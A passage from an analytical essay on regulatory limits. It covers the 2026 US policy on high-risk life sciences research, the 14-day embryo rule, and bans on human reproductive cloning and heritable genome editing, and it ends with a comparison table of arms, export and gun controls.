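The replacement policy came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, keeps the seven outcomes and again relies on predicting what an experiment will produce. It bans federal funding for any experiment that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of those outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life.

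A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers experiments that "could potentially result" in the same outcomes. Agencies may fund these if a new review body finds that they do not belong in the banned category. Whether an experiment can be funded therefore depends largely on the difference between "a substantial risk" and "could potentially", and the policy defines neither phrase. It defines "has the potential" in much the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but neither category's definition uses "has the potential".

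For now, the 2025 suspension still applies to scientists with flagged projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that their work would remain paused until the agency set its own requirements. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ended on 17 November, but another gives them 180 days, which would end in January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with NIH notices up to 16 November, still had the policy on its watch list and showed no NIH guidance.

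The ban applies only to federal money. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report privately funded work of this kind, but those that receive none are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Stopping all such research would require a new law. The policy also permits designing new pathogens entirely on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead monitor the use of AI in biology.

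### Applying the rules to the two cases

| Rule | Ferret influenza studies | Coronavirus hybrids in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Covered | NIH decided they were not covered |
| 2017 framework | Probably covered, so reviewed | Probably not covered, on NIH's forecast |
| 2024 policy | Covered, so reviewed | Unclear, because experts could disagree about the likely result |
| 2025 order | Funding suspended | Funding ended because the work was in China |
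| 2026 policy | Funding banned | Funding banned because the work was in China |

The ferret studies are easy to classify because the researchers were trying to produce a more transmissible virus. The coronavirus grant is harder to classify. The last two rules would have stopped the work because of where it took place. If the same experiments had taken place in Texas, officials would again have had to predict how the hybrids would behave. NIH reviewed the experiments in 2016 and did not expect the result in the mice.

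### A list, a review or a ban

Some scientists prefer a short list of pathogens because a laboratory can tell immediately whether it has a listed one. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the latest policy as a move away from such lists towards a judgement about consequences. But a list goes out of date, as the chemical weapons schedules did with Novichok, and nobody could have listed the COVID-19 virus in 2018. In addition, most experiments on a listed pathogen are harmless, so regulators can use a list to find the laboratories that need attention but not to decide which experiments to stop.

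Reviewing research by its expected outcome can cover unfamiliar pathogens, and in 2023 the biosecurity advisers wanted to extend this kind of review. But experts can disagree enormously about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, allowing for his own laboratory's precautions, put the risk at less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, so the result of a review could easily depend on who conducts it.

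Supporters of a ban argue that no likely benefit justifies some of these experiments, and that reviewers who can approve them sometimes will. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the 2026 policy as the first explicit prohibition. ASM replied that the policy's broad categories would make the country worse at responding to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

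The case for banning experiments meant to make a deadly virus spread between people is persuasive. For most other work, a ban requires the same forecast as a review, and a mistake in either direction does more harm. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the 2026 policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that officials working from a broad definition may be too strict at first.

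### Who makes the forecast

Scientists usually make the first prediction about how dangerous their own experiments are, and they lose time or money if they call the work dangerous. Their university has a similar conflict, since it receives part of the grant. Under the 2017 framework, NIH decided which of the projects it wanted to fund should go to the HHS review group. Outsiders could not easily judge that group because little was known about who sat on it, according to a GAO finding reported in The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

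The 2026 policy deals with part of this problem. Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls into either category, and a university official must certify the application under penalty of law. A university committee of at least five people with no conflict of interest then assesses the risks of any flagged work. The new national review body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work was not dangerous, so it can find projects that nobody flagged.

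The agencies that fund the research set up the review body, which only makes recommendations to them. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Risky Research Review Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a separate board to review federal funding for high-risk biology.

The penalties create a different incentive, because a laboratory that fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose its federal funding for up to five years. A cautious university may therefore flag harmless projects or avoid the field altogether. In the 虎嗅网 article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Whether or not officials intended that, a scientist planning a tuberculosis study must now consider that a wrong prediction could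 cost far more than the grant.

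## The 14-day limit on growing human embryos

The rule for growing human embryos in the laboratory has been to stop by day 14. This is much simpler than the task facing scientists who work with dangerous pathogens, who have to predict what an experiment will produce. Committees first proposed the 14-day limit in 1979 and 1984, and many countries adopted it. It is one of the clearest examples of a bright line, but for most of its history nobody was able to grow an embryo past day 14.

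British law requires researchers to stop growing an embryo 14 days after they began creating it, or when the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner. The primitive streak is a groove that marks out the main axis of the future body. The limit applies to embryos that never leave the laboratory, and separate rules cover cloning and genome editing for reproduction.

### Where the number came from

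The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. The next year the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare found research on IVF embryos ethically acceptable on several conditions. One was that nobody kept an embryo alive past the stage when implantation in the womb is normally complete, which the board put at 14 days. The board used "acceptable" to mean only that the research was defensible, and it acknowledged that people could still reasonably object.

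Britain set up its own committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In its 1984 report, the committee chose the same 14-day limit for different reasons. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the committee considered when an embryo might feel pain and when it becomes a single, definite individual.

The primitive streak appears at around day 14 or 15, at the start of gastrulation, when cells move into the layers that later form the organs. Until about then, an embryo can split into twins or merge with another embryo. Someone who believes that only an individual can have a right to life could therefore accept research before the streak appears and oppose it afterwards. When the streak appears, the embryo also has no nervous system, so it cannot feel pain.

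Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, argued that pain could not settle where to set the limit, because a rule based on pain would let a scientist keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate. Most of her committee thought the benefits of research justified using embryos at the earliest stage. Some members disagreed, because even an embryo of a few cells could become a person. Warnock described the choice of 14 days as "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive".

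The committee also had a political reason for wanting a precise limit. The public wanted to know that "no nameless horrors" were going on in laboratories, and scientists wanted to work without the threat of private prosecutions. The committee proposed that every project need a licence and that keeping an embryo alive beyond 14 days be a separate crime. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990.

Decades later, in BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, Warnock said the fixed number was the only reason the proposals got through Parliament. She was sure a limit defined by a stage of development would have failed, whereas "everybody can count up to 14, and everybody can keep a record". Parliament did include a stage of development, but only to require stopping sooner if the primitive streak appeared before day 14.

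### Law in some countries, guidance in others

*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) found that almost every country whose rules specifically permit embryo research uses some version of the limit. In Britain, breaking it is a criminal offence. A South African statute lets a minister permit research on embryos up to 14 days old (*Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, 2025). Chinese government ministries included the limit in ethical guidelines they issued in 2003. Germany needs no time limit because it bans destructive embryo research altogether.

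The United States proposed the limit first but never made it federal law. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but the bar does not cover privately funded work. In many states, private laboratories that respect the 14-day limit do so because of professional guidelines and their institutions' review committees.

### Why a partly arbitrary limit can last

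The economist Thomas Schelling offered a general explanation for why people settle on limits like this one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without being able to communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station was a good answer mainly because each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and argued that limits in war can work the same way. Enemies could settle on using no gas without discussing it, but "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

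The 14-day limit benefits from already being established. A scientist who asks for 16 days has to explain why 16 is better than 15 or 20, and an opponent who wants 10 has the same difficulty. Both may prefer to keep 14, even if neither thinks it is exactly right, because reopening the question could leave them with something worse.

The history of the 14-day limit gives this argument some support, because it shows that people who disagreed about why an embryo mattered could still agree on when to stop growing it. The American board tied day 14 to implantation, while the British committee tied it mainly to individuality.

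However, a limit that rests on a compromise is hard to defend once people question its reasons. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* (2025) argues that none of the main theories of moral status leads to a line at day 14. If an embryo matters because it is human or could become a person, research on it is wrong from the first day, but if it matters only once it can feel or think, a 14-day limit is far too early. The argument from twinning is also open to challenge. *Zygotes are Persisting Organisms* (2026) points out that if a human individual exists before day 14, one of the main justifications for the rule fails.

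Schelling's argument can still hold despite these objections, as long as no other number stands out. The argument is only that people will struggle to agree on a replacement, not that 14 days is morally correct. But it is a much weaker defense against a rival limit with reasons of its own, and Warnock's point about counting applies equally well to 28 days.

### The experiments of 2016

When the limit became law, laboratories could keep a human embryo alive for only five or six days. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (2018) notes that 14 days had seemed more than enough time for research. Scientists therefore gave up nothing by accepting the limit, and their compliance over the next quarter of a century does not show that the limit restrained them.

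In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported growing embryos to days 12 and 13, using a new method that let embryos attach to a dish and keep developing without a womb. Both teams ended their experiments by day 14. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (2021) notes that the Cambridge team had to obey the law, while both teams were respecting an international norm. The American team's decision to stop is modest evidence that the norm could restrain researchers without a law, although a laboratory that ignored it would have risked its reputation and its chances of publication.

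In a commentary published with the experiments, three supporters of embryo research, led by the bioethicist Insoo Hyun, called for revisiting the limit. They acknowledged that the rule had worked "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it", as quoted by The Verge Today. In 2019 two Chinese teams grew monkey embryos for 20 days, which suggested that human embryos could also survive past day 14. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote in 2026 that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the technology fails.

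Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026) that scientists began asking for an extension once it seemed feasible to grow embryos past day 14. She suggests that the rule may never have been a moral constraint, only a signal to the public that some things were off limits. Her account fits the timing, but scientists also had little reason to argue for longer experiments while those experiments were impossible.

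### Proposals for a longer limit

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, was the first major body to relax the limit. Its 2016 guidelines prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. In 2021 it removed that absolute prohibition without setting a new limit and called for public discussion in each country. Where the public supported longer experiments and the law allowed them, specialist reviewers could consider proposals one at a time. The change did not override any national law, but it removed the main written barrier in places that relied on guidelines.

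Supporters of an extension want to study the period between day 14 and about day 28, after which scientists can use donated tissue from miscarriages and abortions. Many birth defects begin in those two weeks. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2026) gives the example of the heart, which is prone to errors because it needs many interactions between different groups of cells. Researchers also hope to learn more about miscarriage and spina bifida.

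It is uncertain how much scientists would learn by growing embryos past 14 days. An embryo in a dish may not develop as it would in a womb, and research on the second week became practical only in 2016. A 2017 Nuffield Council on Bioethics workshop found no significant grounds for expecting a longer limit to bring rapid progress. Smajdor adds that the scientists who promise medical benefits also stand to gain most directly from extending it.

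The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a 28-day limit in October 2023. In November 2024 Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended letting researchers apply case by case to grow embryos for up to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Both proposals require legislation. Britain would also have to change its law's wording about the primitive streak, or experiments would still have to end at about day 14.

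On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, recommended that Britain extend its limit to 30 days. Its review included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, welcomed the proposal and noted that Britain already has a regulator to oversee such work. But the 14-day limit is still the law, and PoliticsHome reports that the government has not formally responded even to the broader reforms the HFEA proposed in 2023.

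The public may be more willing to move the limit than Warnock was. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people in Britain, 48 per cent supported an extension to as long as 28 days and 19 per cent wanted to keep the current limit. Another 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research entirely, and 23 per cent did not know. Participants in a 2023 public dialogue were generally open to a modest extension but worried that each extension would make the next one easier.

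Supporters of an extension can reply that a society is entitled to change its rules. According to the Nuffield Council's summary, Chan sees the limit as something that can serve as a fence where people pause and decide whether to go further. British scientists have followed that process so far by asking for a change in the law instead of breaking it. But people who accepted embryo research in the 1980s because it would stop at day 14 could fairly ask why they should trust a new limit.

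A new limit would need its own focal point. A 2025 article in *Nature*, excerpted in Briefly's *Human embryo research*, proposes the closing of the neural tube, which later forms the brain and spinal cord. The closing is visible and happens at about four weeks, so it could mark day 28 as the primitive streak marked day 14. The Nuffield Council's choice of 30 days weakens that advantage a little, because Parliament would now have to choose between 28 and 30 days.

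### Embryo models made from stem cells

Scientists can also study early development without using an embryo. Under the right conditions, human stem cells arrange themselves into structures that resemble an embryo. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel made a model with many features of a 14-day embryo, without using sperm, an egg or a womb. Such models could ease a shortage of embryos for research. British IVF patients donated about 17,000 in 2004 but only 675 in 2019. But scientists still need real embryos to check whether the models are accurate.

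A 14-day limit does not transfer easily to embryo models made from stem cells, because the number of days in culture may not show what stage a model has reached. The Weizmann team's model resembled a 14-day embryo after about eight days in culture, because stem cells skip fertilisation and the first divisions. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* (2026) adds that models may develop at an unpredictable pace, and that some copy only part of an embryo.

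The models may also fall outside the legal definition of an embryo. The Nuffield Council reports that Britain's existing regulations do not cover research on them, although scientists have had a voluntary code of practice since 2024. Australia treated some models as embryos, which the council says effectively stopped the research there. The council wants Parliament to state that models are legally distinct from embryos and to ban implanting models in a person or an animal for reproduction.

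The stem cell society's 2021 guidelines required specialist review before work began on embryo models that could represent a whole embryo, including its supporting tissues. Researchers only had to report partial models to an oversight committee. That distinction became harder to apply as the models improved, and the society dropped it in 2025. All three-dimensional models now need a scientific justification, a defined end point and suitable oversight.

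Both versions forbid transferring a model into a womb. The 2025 guidelines also forbid growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might be able to survive as a baby. Neither version sets a maximum number of days. Reviewers therefore have to judge how close a model is to that point, and the only way to be certain would be to let it keep developing.

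## Bans on human reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing

Most bans on human reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing draw the line at transfer to a womb, as the guidelines on embryo models do. Reproductive cloning would create a child with the same genes as an existing person. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on.

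To clone an animal, a scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy, and makes the egg start dividing. To edit a human embryo, a scientist usually injects the egg around the time of fertilisation with a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point. Both methods produce an embryo in a dish. Many countries let scientists study such an embryo or take stem cells from it. The embryo can become a child only if somebody transfers it to a womb.

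Since 2021, a single article of China's criminal code has made it a crime, in serious cases, to implant a cloned or gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal. A court only has to establish whether somebody transferred the embryo. But a cloned or edited embryo looks like any other under a microscope, so an IVF clinic could carry out a banned transfer without knowing it.

### Cloning laws after Dolly

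Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell, was born near Edinburgh in 1996. Her creators started with 277 eggs, which produced 29 embryos fit to transfer and one lamb. They announced her birth in February 1997, and within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. California banned human reproductive cloning that year, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in 1998.

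The 1990 British act that set the 14-day limit defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning skips. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the act therefore did not apply to cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed a law making it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation. Higher courts later decided that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos all along.

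The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban all human cloning, including for research, but the Senate never agreed. Some states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains that anyone trying to clone a person would need its permission. The ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos also covers cloned embryos, according to NIH's *Human Embryo Research and Cloning Ban*.

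### How the UN treaty failed

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. All UN members agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. But the United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries wanted the treaty to also ban research cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo for its stem cells and destroy it. They argued that a narrower treaty would let scientists create human embryos provided they killed them. They also doubted that anyone could stop a doctor from transferring a cloned embryo to a woman's uterus once laboratories had a supply.

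Britain and other countries that allowed research cloning refused to ban it, because they hoped it would lead to treatments for diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question of a cloning treaty. A year later members gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration, which is not legally binding.

The General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning* lists 36 members as absent, so fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. The declaration calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that thought research cloning was compatible with human dignity and the protection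 of life could claim it already complied. Britain's ambassador called the text a "weak, nonbinding political statement", Fox News reported, and Britain, South Korea and the Netherlands said their research would continue.

The countries that wanted the wider ban could probably have had a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, but they settled for a statement that laboratories could ignore.

### Cloning that is still legal

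Farmers and breeders clone prize cattle and polo ponies, and an American company will clone a customer's dog for about $50,000. In 2008 the FDA concluded that food from cloned cattle, pigs and goats is as safe as any other.

Research cloning took longer to produce results. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, but he had fabricated the data. A team in Oregon succeeded in 2013. By then many laboratories had lost interest, because Japanese scientists had turned ordinary body cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using an embryo.

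In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the birth of two long-tailed macaques, the first monkeys cloned by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. The team wanted genetically identical animals for studying disease. They transferred 79 embryos made with cells from a monkey fetus to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. They also transferred 181 embryos made with cells from adult monkeys to 42 surrogates, but the two infants born from these soon died.

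### Why there is no verified human clone

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It never let independent scientists test her, and nobody has produced better evidence of a human clone since.

The law explains only part of this. Many countries had no cloning law for years after Dolly, and a determined doctor could have worked in one of them. Professional norms probably deterred most scientists who had the skill, since cloning a person would have ended their careers. But a norm prevents a practice only if every capable scientist follows it, and the birth of gene-edited babies in China in 2018 showed that one scientist may be willing to defy it.

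The danger is a stronger explanation. If the 2018 monkey results applied to people, each healthy baby would require about ten surrogate mothers, most of whom would miscarry or never become pregnant. Even that figure, which comes from fetal cells, is too optimistic for most likely customers. Someone who wanted to clone themselves would have to use adult cells, which produced no surviving monkeys.

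Sandberg's explanation, low demand, is also plausible, because cloning offers most people very little they can't get another way. An infertile couple can use IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary. A clone of a dead child would be a younger identical twin with a different life and none of the same memories. The remaining demand comes mainly from people who want a genetically related child and can't have one otherwise, and from a few who want a copy of themselves.

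The trade in cloned dogs suggests that some people will pay for a genetic copy when failed attempts harm only animals. Demand for human clones may be low partly because cloning is dangerous. If it became as safe as IVF, more people might want it, and only then could anyone tell how much the ban itself does to prevent human cloning.

### The laws on heritable editing

The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) summarises a survey of 106 countries that found relevant laws or guidelines in 96 of them. Seventy-five countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those allowed exceptions. Only 23 prohibited editing embryos in the laboratory, while 11 explicitly permitted it and most had no specific rule.

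No country's law explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), but it isn't always clear whether a country forbids it. South Africa prohibits reproductive cloning in a section of its health law that also mentions manipulating the genetic material of embryos. Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase bans heritable editing or only manipulation for cloning. The country's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates asked for wider consultation. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision.

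The United States blocks trials that use edited embryos through a rider, a short provision that Congress attaches to the FDA's annual budget. Normally a company that wants to test a new treatment on people applies to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reviewing applications to use edited embryos, trials might have begun by default. The rider therefore bars the agency from receiving these applications and prevents any from taking effect.

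Congress has attached the rider to spending bills since December 2015 (Advisory Board, 2019) and has to renew it each time. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee put it back by voice vote. The 2027 spending bill that passed in June includes it again, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026).

The rider does not restrict laboratory work. *The Regulation of Human Germline Genome Modification in the United States* explains that scientists in most states may edit embryos as long as they follow federal regulations. But the rider does block a treatment, permitted in Britain, for women who carry faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Doctors move the nucleus of the woman's egg or embryo into a donor egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The rider bars this because a daughter born from the treatment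 can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child was born the following year. He Jiankui had recruited couples in which the father had HIV and tried to disable a gene that the virus relies on to enter cells. Clinics could already wash sperm to prevent fathers from infecting their children, so the edit offered at most some protection later in life, and there is no proof that it provided any.

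Chinese ministry guidelines from 2003 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. The court found that the three had forged ethics documents. In March 2021, implanting edited or cloned embryos became a specific crime in China, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

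He Jiankui left prison in 2022. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has returned to gene-editing research without the Chinese government's support.

Prevention clearly failed in this case, since no regulator knew about the pregnancies until it was too late. The response was more effective. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and the three children remain the only people confirmed to have been born from embryos with deliberately edited DNA.

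### Companies and the 2025 call for a moratorium

In May 2025 three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. They recommended stronger laws against its clinical use, restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials, and the denial of funding and academic rewards to scientists who went ahead anyway, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Their members sell or develop treatments that edit a patient's non-reproductive cells, and the organisations said they worried that a premature attempt on embryos could damage the field's credibility.

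Companies were already pursuing heritable genome editing. That August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new firm, then called Manhattan Project, wanted to work on gene-edited babies "in the light, with transparency". Two other startups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The three organisations repeated their call in November 2025 in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing these commercial efforts.

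Tie's first company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and she launched another, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and follow federal and state rules. But the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that she has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal restrictions.

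Other companies have considered going abroad. Undark cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Preventive might run experiments in the United Arab Emirates. An American doctor had already gone abroad to provide the mitochondrial treatment that Congress had blocked, transferring the embryo in Mexico and announcing the first birth after the treatment in 2016.

Private contracts also restrict heritable editing. The Broad Institute, which licenses two newer and more precise editing methods, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. But university research groups don't need a written licence for their own laboratory work. In June 2026, a team at Columbia University reported using one of these methods, base editing, on human embryos. The team did not start a pregnancy and called clinical use premature, according to Scientific American.

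The Columbia work was legal, but it worried some scientists because it made the banned step look more achievable. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that Alexis Komor, who helped to develop gene editing, said the work might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" and could open the floodgates. A company that screens IVF embryos had supported the research. A general weakness of banning only the last step is that laboratories can solve most of the technical problems before anyone breaks the law.

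By late 2026 no company had announced a pregnancy. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics was still trying to show that its technology's benefits outweigh the risks.

### How much demand there is for editing

Heritable editing has a medical purpose that cloning lacks. If both parents have sickle cell disease, every embryo they produce will normally inherit it, so IVF with genetic testing cannot find a healthy one. Gene therapy can treat some patients after birth, but they can still pass the mutation to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out. Gene therapy often costs millions of dollars per patient, but the scientist who later co-founded Preventive estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

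Few couples would need genome editing to have a healthy, genetically related child. When both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene such as the one behind cystic fibrosis, about three in four of their embryos will be free of the disease, so doctors can usually choose one of those. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples certain to pass one on, compared with about 96,000 births through IVF. A 2020 report by American and British scientific academies suggested that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands of couples certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

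A dozen births a year would not support several companies. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, thinks doctors could later offer editing to patients who produce only a few embryos, some of them affected. That would mean treating healthy embryos too, because doctors have to edit before they can test. Other people in the field are more interested in improving healthy children. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, showed a slide describing heritable modification as "Only for Enhancement". Berry said most people in the room wanted a smarter baby.

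Nobody can yet sell an edit that reliably raises a child's intelligence, because intelligence depends on many genes as well as on upbringing, and scientists do not know which combination to change. The ban on heritable editing has faced willing investors and a small group of patients, which is more than the cloning ban ever faced. Its record so far is therefore better evidence than cloning's that such a ban can survive demand, but it has not yet faced its hardest test, which would be parents who could buy a reliable advantage for their child.

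### A permanent ban, a moratorium or a regulated path

Supporters of a permanent ban think the main danger is social, so better technology would not remove it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* (2020) argues that scientists were right when they broadly agreed never to make changes that descendants would inherit. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University told Undark that some parents might use editing reluctantly, such as a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour. If enough families gave in to such pressures, others would find it harder to refuse.

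That argument is persuasive about enhancement but offers little to a couple who both have sickle cell disease. The South African lawyer Donrich Thaldar argues that his country's constitutional protection of reproductive choices should cover heritable editing, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan add that new ways of reversing an edit weaken the objection that a mistake would last for generations (*Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers*, 2026). But a method of reversal would also need testing, and it could not restore the years of health lost by someone the original edit had harmed.

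The case for a moratorium rests more on safety. Editing may change only some of an embryo's cells, or change them in different ways, producing a mixture called a mosaic. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells is weak evidence about the rest. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), Smith and Hunt also cite the lack of medical need and the unresolved ethical questions. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), the stem cell biologist Knoepfler likewise wants a temporary halt.

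The proposal's weak point is its fixed term of ten years from 2025. Nobody knows whether scientists will have solved the mosaic problem by 2035, so the moratorium could keep some families waiting after the safety reason for it has gone, or expire while the procedure is still dangerous. According to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*, some scientists opposed even an earlier proposal, published in *Nature* in 2019, that would have had governments agree not to approve pregnancies from edited embryos "unless certain conditions are met".

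Others would let regulators approve a narrow set of uses. The 2020 academies' report said any first uses should be limited to serious single-gene diseases in couples who otherwise have little or no chance of having an unaffected child. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international standards before clinical use begins, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). *Striking a Balance*, a legal analysis of the American rider, considers adding a specific exception to it. Britain already takes this approach to the mitochondrial treatment. Its regulator approves each patient separately, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born through the treatment.

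However, the British rule permits one procedure for one kind of disease. Embryo editing could change almost any gene, so a regulator would have to decide which diseases are serious enough and check that clinics made only the approved edits. Under the present bans, an inspector only has to show that a clinic transferred an edited embryo to prove a violation.

A regulator also could not responsibly approve a trial today, even for the couples with the strongest claim, because the tests needed to confirm that an embryo is safe to transfer would destroy it. That favours a moratorium for now, but governments would do better to make lifting it depend on a reliable test for mosaic embryos and a public decision on which diseases qualify than to set an end date of 2035.

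## Why some of these lines held and others gave way

The bans on heritable genome editing have had one known violation so far, a better record than most. The table below shows how each case did on the three tests of whether a line held. For export controls, the first test is whether the buyers they were meant to exclude went without the item. The last row covers a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people.

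| Case | Banned form stayed rare | Permitted uses continued | Definition lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Partly: large secret programmes, little use | Yes: biotechnology grew | Yes: purpose test unchanged |
| Chemical weapons | Mostly: states destroyed declared stocks, but some cheated | Yes: industry carried on | Yes: only the lists changed |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes: nine nuclear-armed states | Yes: reactors in dozens of countries | Mostly: enrichment still in dispute |
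| Iran's 2015 enrichment limits | Only until 2019, after the US left | Yes: low enrichment stayed legal | Yes: inspectors could measure it |
| Missile exports | Partly: determined states built their own | Partly: some space launchers ended | Partly: light warheads and drones forced changes |
| Encryption exports | No: anyone could copy software | Partly: foreign buyers got weak keys | No: officials raised the limit, then dropped it |
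| AI chip exports to China | Unclear: extent of smuggling unknown | Partly: officials later restricted permitted chips | No: Nvidia designed around it |
| US machine guns | Partly: registered guns rare in crime, conversions rising | Yes: most other guns stayed on sale | No: new devices fell outside it |
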